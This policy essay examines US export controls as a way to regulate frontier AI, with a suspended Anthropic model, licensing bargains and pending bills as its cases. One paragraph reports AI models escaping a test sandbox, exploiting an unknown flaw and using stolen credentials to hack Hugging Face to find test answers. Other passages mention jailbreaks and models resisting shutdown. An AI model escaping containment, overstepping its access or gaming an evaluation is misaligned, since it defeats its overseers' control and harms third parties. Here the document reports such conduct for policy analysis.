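Governments have tried to control the spread of hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member then controls under its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added an entry on "intrusion software". They defined this as software that gets around a device's defenses and then takes or changes data, or makes the device run someone else's instructions.

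The members listed the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list the software itself, so a traveler with an infected laptop would not become an exporter.

Security researchers thought this wording covered them too. They often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Explaining the exploit to a software company in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software, and so could discussing an attack in progress with a colleague abroad. In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring a license for exports to every country except Canada. It received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and dropped the proposal. That year HP pulled out of a contest in Tokyo that pays researchers for finding flaws in phones, because it was unsure what Japan's version of the rules allowed.

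The United States renegotiated the entry with the other members, and they narrowed it in December 2017. The phrase "command and control" replaced broader wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software, and it better describes what a spyware company sells. The members also exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Moussouris helped negotiate these changes for the United States. BIS put the controls into effect in March 2022, with an exception that lets companies send most of these items to most countries without a license, though generally not to government users in places such as China and Russia.

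A license requirement only stops the sales that a government wants to stop. The spyware trade, for example, survived being added to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists in 2013. Italy approved exports by Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the control, until it revoked the firm's general license in 2016. Israel is not a member of the arrangement but follows its lists, and its defense ministry approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists. The control did have some effect in Germany, where prosecutors in 2023 charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a license.

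The 2017 exemption is the most useful part of the episode for AI, because it let researchers keep sharing what they found while the tools stayed under control. Lutnick's letter had no similar exemption. Copying it for a model would be awkward, though, because a provider often can't tell whether someone who asks for an exploit wants to report the flaw or use it. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) describe a similar danger in biology, where they think rules against the spread of bioweapons may be making such weapons more likely.

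### Would other countries join?

An American control would work better if other countries restricted their own models. Wassenaar is the natural place to agree on this, but its members decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, could block an agreement. The United States got around this problem in 2024 when it introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools alongside a smaller group of allies that had adopted similar ones.

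The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, could accommodate a control on model weights. Its definition of export includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU, which would cover a developer that sends its weights to a partner in Brazil or lets foreigners download them. It is less clear that letting a foreigner put questions to the model makes the model itself available to her.

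The regulation's main list follows Wassenaar and similar agreements and has no entry for model weights. The regulation also generally exempts software in the public domain, so open weights would probably be exempt, as they are in the United States. Article 9 allows a member state to control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, and Article 10 lets other members apply that control to their own exporters. France could therefore restrict the closed weights of Mistral, its leading AI developer, without waiting for the EU to act. But France would have little reason to help with a ban that shuts out French customers.

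China matters much more, because its companies make the best open models. Its government already has the legal means to restrict them. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to users to its catalogue of technologies that need an export license, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The Export Control Law of the same year lets officials put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years. Like the American deemed-export rule, it also covers Chinese people and companies that supply controlled items to foreigners, wherever they do so.

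Uren reported in July that Beijing seemed to be considering restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. That month Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, which some observers took as Beijing's final decision. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that Xi then spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Moonshot was still able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

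If Beijing did stop such releases, the best new open-weight models would probably come from American companies, whose releases BIS could restrict by changing its own rules. An American ban would then gain much more time than it would now. But the Chinese government would be acting for its own reasons and could change its mind, and the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded would still work.

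## What goes wrong when trade law stands in for safety regulation?

A license requirement can keep a hosted model from some foreign users for a few months, but it does nothing about an equally dangerous American user, because export law depends on where an item goes and who receives it. Safety regulation instead addresses what can go wrong with a product, whoever is using it.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was outwardly much like the June 2026 directive. In March 2019, after two of the planes had crashed within five months, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered American airlines to stop flying them. The order took effect immediately and cost one company a great deal of money.

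| | June 2026 directive | 737 MAX grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models | Signs that the two crashes were alike |
| People it covered | Foreign persons | Every US airline that flew the plane, and anyone flying it in US airspace |
| People it aimed to protect | Americans, against foreign powers | Passengers and crews |
| Evidence in the order | None | Wreckage from the second crash and satellite tracking data |
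| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary, without an interagency review | The FAA |
| What the company had to fix | Nothing specified | Software, wiring and the flight manual, in a list that the FAA published in November 2020 |
| What the public learned | Only Anthropic's summary, until Bloomberg published the letter four days later | The order and its reasons, the same day |

The FAA did not handle the Boeing 737 MAX especially well. It had certified the flawed design, and it grounded the plane only after regulators in China and Europe had done so. But Boeing, the airlines and their passengers could see from the FAA's grounding order what worried the agency.

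Anthropic had to work out what would end the ban. The letter only required licenses for foreign persons, so the direct way to comply was to identify its foreign users. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that during the ban Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The classifier that now blocks the Amazon jailbreak came out of the negotiations, and the letter did not require it.

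### An American with a jailbreak

Suppose a US citizen in Ohio finds a much worse jailbreak than Amazon's. He gets Fable 5 to write a working attack and uses it to lock up the records of a hospital in Cleveland.

Nothing has left the country and no foreign person has received anything, so BIS has no export to license. Commerce could still send Anthropic a letter, on the theory that a foreign spy might find the same jailbreak. But the letter would not affect the man's account. Evidence about the hospital wouldn't help Commerce justify the letter, since the military-intelligence rule requires the risk to come from a foreign intelligence service. And because such letters are private, this one would not warn other hospitals.

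Prosecutors could charge him with hacking, and in June President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Anthropic could also close his account. Neither step would make Anthropic repair the flaw, and the next person to find it may be more careful not to get caught.

In June, Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If it builds a reliable nationality check, it can comply fully with the next letter and still serve every American. So an export order works as a safety measure only while companies cannot reliably check their users' nationality.

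### How voluntary review became less voluntary

Ten days before the June directive, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government models above a set threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models".

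A participating developer gives officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with the officials to choose those partners. Because this period comes before even early customers get the model, a developer that staggers its release could wait much longer than a month to sell to everyone.

Trump also said this part of the order should not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On June 8, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath was unconvinced, arguing in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, Lutnick signed his letter to Anthropic.

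The letter probably didn't contradict the order as a matter of law, though *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls it a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers, one of which Commerce used. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer doesn't much care which statute the threat comes from.

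OpenAI decided next, announcing on June 26 that it was starting GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of partners at the government's request. It also said it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his announcement with "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

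No one has reported that OpenAI received an order, and in theory it could have launched on schedule. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is an inference, but a reasonable one, because Fable 5 was still offline on the day OpenAI agreed to wait.

The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing regime in which nobody knew the requirements. It argued that even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

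The government focused on who would get GPT-5.6, but the worst known incident involving the model had nothing to do with customers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to do this. An export license would not have helped, because the danger arose during the developer's own testing and no foreign buyer was involved.

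### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, explicitly linked the review program to the export power at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" of any company that does not follow the path in the executive order, and that the industry now knows this (S&P Global, 2026).

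Kessler also explained why the June letter had skipped interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to create a license requirement by letter. If Anthropic had applied to serve one French bank, the application could have gone to all three departments, yet BIS did not need their sign-off to cut off all of France.

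When asked about the evidence, Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center. Commerce has not published an assessment, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought well of Fable 5's launch safeguards.

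Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies are increasingly set out in private letters to single companies. Some Republicans were uneasy too. Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, and Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But he expected more rules on the release of frontier models.

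### Promises and deadlines

Officials had until August 1 to finish the framework. According to the Center for American Progress, they reportedly completed it in early August but declined to publish it. On August 3, a group of senators including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner asked the administration what standards it uses to decide that a model is too risky, how a company can challenge a restriction, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and one open question Conner listed was whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments.

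Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before and after release. If an American export rule kept a model from foreign testers, it would remove one of the few independent checks on the developer's own claims.

The administration has since turned to voluntary public commitments. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

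These promises are closer to safety regulation than anything in the June letter. They apply to several companies, and an auditor can look at hazards unrelated to foreigners. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. The commitments are also voluntary, so the tools Kessler described may be the government's quickest way to punish a company that breaks them. To use those tools against a company that hired a poor auditor, Commerce would have to say that the company's foreign customers had become a threat.

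### Bargaining over a license

A safety rule sets out in advance what a company must do to sell its product. When the government decides each export license separately, it can demand things in return that have nothing to do with the product's danger.

The clearest example involves chips. In August 2025, four months after BIS began requiring licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H20, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China in return for licenses. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China for a 25 percent share. The next month he imposed a 25 percent tariff on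 such chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China.

Congress barred Commerce from charging fees for license applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for the 15 percent deal was weak. But the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses. The payment also didn't make anyone safer, because it didn't change how much an H20 could help the Chinese army. Defenders of the sales argued that the H20 was outdated and that selling it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which may justify granting the licenses but doesn't justify charging for them.

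There is no sign that Anthropic paid money to get its models back, but its bargain was similar. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, which Commerce may or may not have asked for and which have little to do with whether one jailbreak still works. Spencer Fane calls the outcome "a leash, not a pardon", and points out that it left every other developer without a standard and gave nothing to the customers who had lost the service.

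Trade negotiations with other governments also affect how BIS uses its powers, as makers of chip-design software found in 2025. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that BIS had not added anyone to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A trade truce with China that began that autumn may be the reason. During that gap, BIS cut off all foreign customers from an American company's new product.

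The Center for American Progress worries that officials who choose the "trusted partners" in secret could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and keep it from the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. Under a published rule, a party or company that lost out could at least ask why the criteria had not applied to its rival.

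### Reasons to keep the export power

Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, makes the government's case more clearly than the government did. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use item they exist for. On this view, if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking skills, the cautious course was to stop the access first and argue about the technical merits later.

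Speed is the best part of this argument. Both models were offline about nine hours after the government's ultimatum. No other law in force gave an agency a ready way to pull a commercial model because it was dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that another president might legitimately have done much the same thing. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

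A private letter can also protect secrets. If American spies had learned from an intercepted message that a Chinese group was using Mythos 5, publishing the evidence would have warned the group. This justifies keeping some facts from the public, but not from everyone. The four House members who questioned the letter offered to hear the answers in a classified session, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They also had to ask who in the administration could decide to restore access, which is not an intelligence secret.

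Voluntary review depends on companies being willing to cooperate. David Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Even if that was unfair to Amodei, a future executive with a far more dangerous model might refuse. Officials could respond faster with an is-informed letter than by using sanctions powers, which require a declared emergency, or by waiting until someone commits a crime with the model.

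These arguments justify the first few days of the ban better than the rest of it. By Sunday, June 14, the models were off and Anthropic's engineers were in Washington, so the need for speed no longer justified leaving the company to guess what standard it had to meet. Urgency also doesn't explain why the order was based on nationality. Commerce used export law because it was available. That is a fair defense of the officials involved, but it is a poor reason to leave the law unchanged.

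### Limits on the letters

One fix would leave the power with BIS but make it harder to abuse. In April 2026, two months before the directive, Representative Michael McCaul introduced a bill to do this, H.R. 8284, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1, and Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a companion bill. In June, McCaul also offered its provisions to the full House in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

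Senator Kevin Cramer's office says the bill would put is-informed letters through the standard interagency process and make any letter expire within 60 days unless BIS publishes the restriction. The text of H.R. 8284 is weaker in two places.

The interagency process applies to a license that BIS considers under a letter, not to the decision to send the letter, so Lutnick could still have signed the June directive without consulting anyone. The 60 days start only when BIS issues a license or other authorization. If it never issues one, the letter can stay secret and in force indefinitely, so the companies that BIS treats most harshly would get the least protection. In Anthropic's case, the 60 days might have started on June 26, if the exemption for Mythos 5's trusted partners counted as an authorization. They would then have ended in late August, after the ban ended on June 30.

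Both problems look like drafting errors, and Congress could fix them by counting from the date of the letter and having the other departments review the letter itself. Even then, 60 days is a long time for a hosted model to be offline. That period is better suited to machine tools and chips, because a single order can take months to fill.

Two smaller parts of the bill would help. BIS would have to publish the factors its officers weigh when they review license applications under a presumption of denial, which is the policy for the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited. It would also have to set up an advisory committee on computing, including AI, with equal numbers of security experts, industry specialists and academics. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements, so BIS could show them a secret jailbreak report before acting on it.

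Even a developer that wins a license could lose much of its model's commercial value while waiting for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats describe a historic backlog at BIS and support a separate bill, from Meeks and the Republican Darrell Issa, that would require the bureau to decide within 90 days and order an audit of its reviews. But a 90-day wait would still use up most of the 148-day lead that Mythos 5 had over the best open-weight models.

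### Laws about deployment

None of these changes would affect the man in Ohio, because H.R. 8284 deals only with exports. To cover him, Congress would need to write a law about dangerous models instead of foreign customers. Mark and Scher expect an agency would need new legislation before it could approve or reject models, since courts want clear permission from Congress for a decision that large. They also worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

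In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in early June, shortly before Fable 5 came out, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes and wants a regulator like the FAA. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers.

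Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a separate framework. An agency could act against a developer that had not published the required reports, had hired an unqualified or biased evaluator, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Penalties would range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

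Anthropic also gave lawmakers several options for restraining the agency. They could require the agency to sue instead of issuing orders itself. In an emergency, they could let it act first, with the restriction lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

Under rules like these, the Ohio man's jailbreak would count because nationality doesn't matter. The Amazon jailbreak probably would not have counted, because no evaluator had found a risk of catastrophe. That result is convenient for Anthropic. One of the options it lists would also stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so officials who learned of a serious flaw from a phone call would first have to get an evaluator to confirm it. Depending on the rules, that could take a day or a month.

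Congress has been working on something milder, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft on June 4. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says the draft would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an auditor licensed by CAISI to check that they do. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction, but the summary lists no power to block a release.

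In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers this the best federal framework proposed so far, but he would not pass it as written because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. He also notes that CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor, but it isn't clear what would happen if the auditor reported that the safeguards were useless.

Obernolte and Trahan went further in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents the bill as part of the same framework. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The same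 official signed the June letter, but under the bill he would have to justify an order on the grounds that the model is dangerous rather than that its users are foreign.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes into more detail about procedure. The Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains its purpose. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their models. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to do so after an incident, in proportion to how serious and urgent it was. That could mean closing only some accounts.

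The company would have to tell its users about the order, as far as practicable, and the Secretary would have to report it to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. After that, the company could go to the D.C. Circuit. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

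The sponsors were mainly thinking of models that escape control. The incidents that trigger the power include a model resisting shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing in a controlled environment don't count, which would exclude the Amazon jailbreak. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began in a test, but the models had left the controlled environment, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it counts.

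| Proposal | When the government could act | What it could do | Would it cover the man in Ohio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8284 | When it sees a risky export, as now | Require a license, with more review and publicity | No |
| Anthropic's framework | After a listed violation, including a finding of catastrophic risk | Fine the company, stop new releases, limit existing models | Yes, if an evaluator judged the flaw that serious |
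| Great American AI Act draft | When a company breaks the rules on reports and audits | Seek fines and injunctions | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict the model | Yes, if the flaw was that serious |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a loss of control or very large harm | Order anything from closing accounts to a shutdown | Perhaps, but only after great damage |

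An attack that locks a single hospital's computers might not meet the standard in any of these proposals, all of which aim at catastrophes. That leaves developers to decide for themselves how much risk of serious but ordinary harm to accept. Car and drug regulators don't leave that choice entirely to manufacturers, though they have had decades to learn what a normal level of risk is.

### Published thresholds

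Any of these laws would need a way to decide which models it covers. Anthropic proposes covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Kill Switch bill sets the thresholds at $100 million worth of computing power and $500 million in revenue. Companies can check numbers like these before they start training.

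Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold comes from classified tests. Officials have a decent reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an enemy could learn what the government can detect. The order lets officials share results with developers, but a company can't plan next year's model around a threshold it doesn't know.

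An agency could publish the score and keep the test secret, roughly as the British AI Security Institute already does. If Commerce had announced in May that it would review any model able to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack, both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had models subject to review, and Commerce would have had to explain any decision to restrict only one company.

A threshold for jailbreaks would be even more useful, because a jailbreak set off the ban. The rating scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could supply one, if someone other than the companies did the scoring. Commerce could then say that it would act on any jailbreak above a certain rating. But a lower-rated jailbreak would no longer be enough to justify action, which may be one reason officials have not rushed to adopt a scale.

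Published thresholds also go out of date. The 10^26 threshold that BIS set in January 2025 does not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and Anthropic concedes that its own lower threshold may eventually need to be replaced by a test of what a model can do. It wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and the Kill Switch bill includes a similar annual update. But the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only three to seven months, so capabilities that only frontier models have at one annual review can be free to download before the next.
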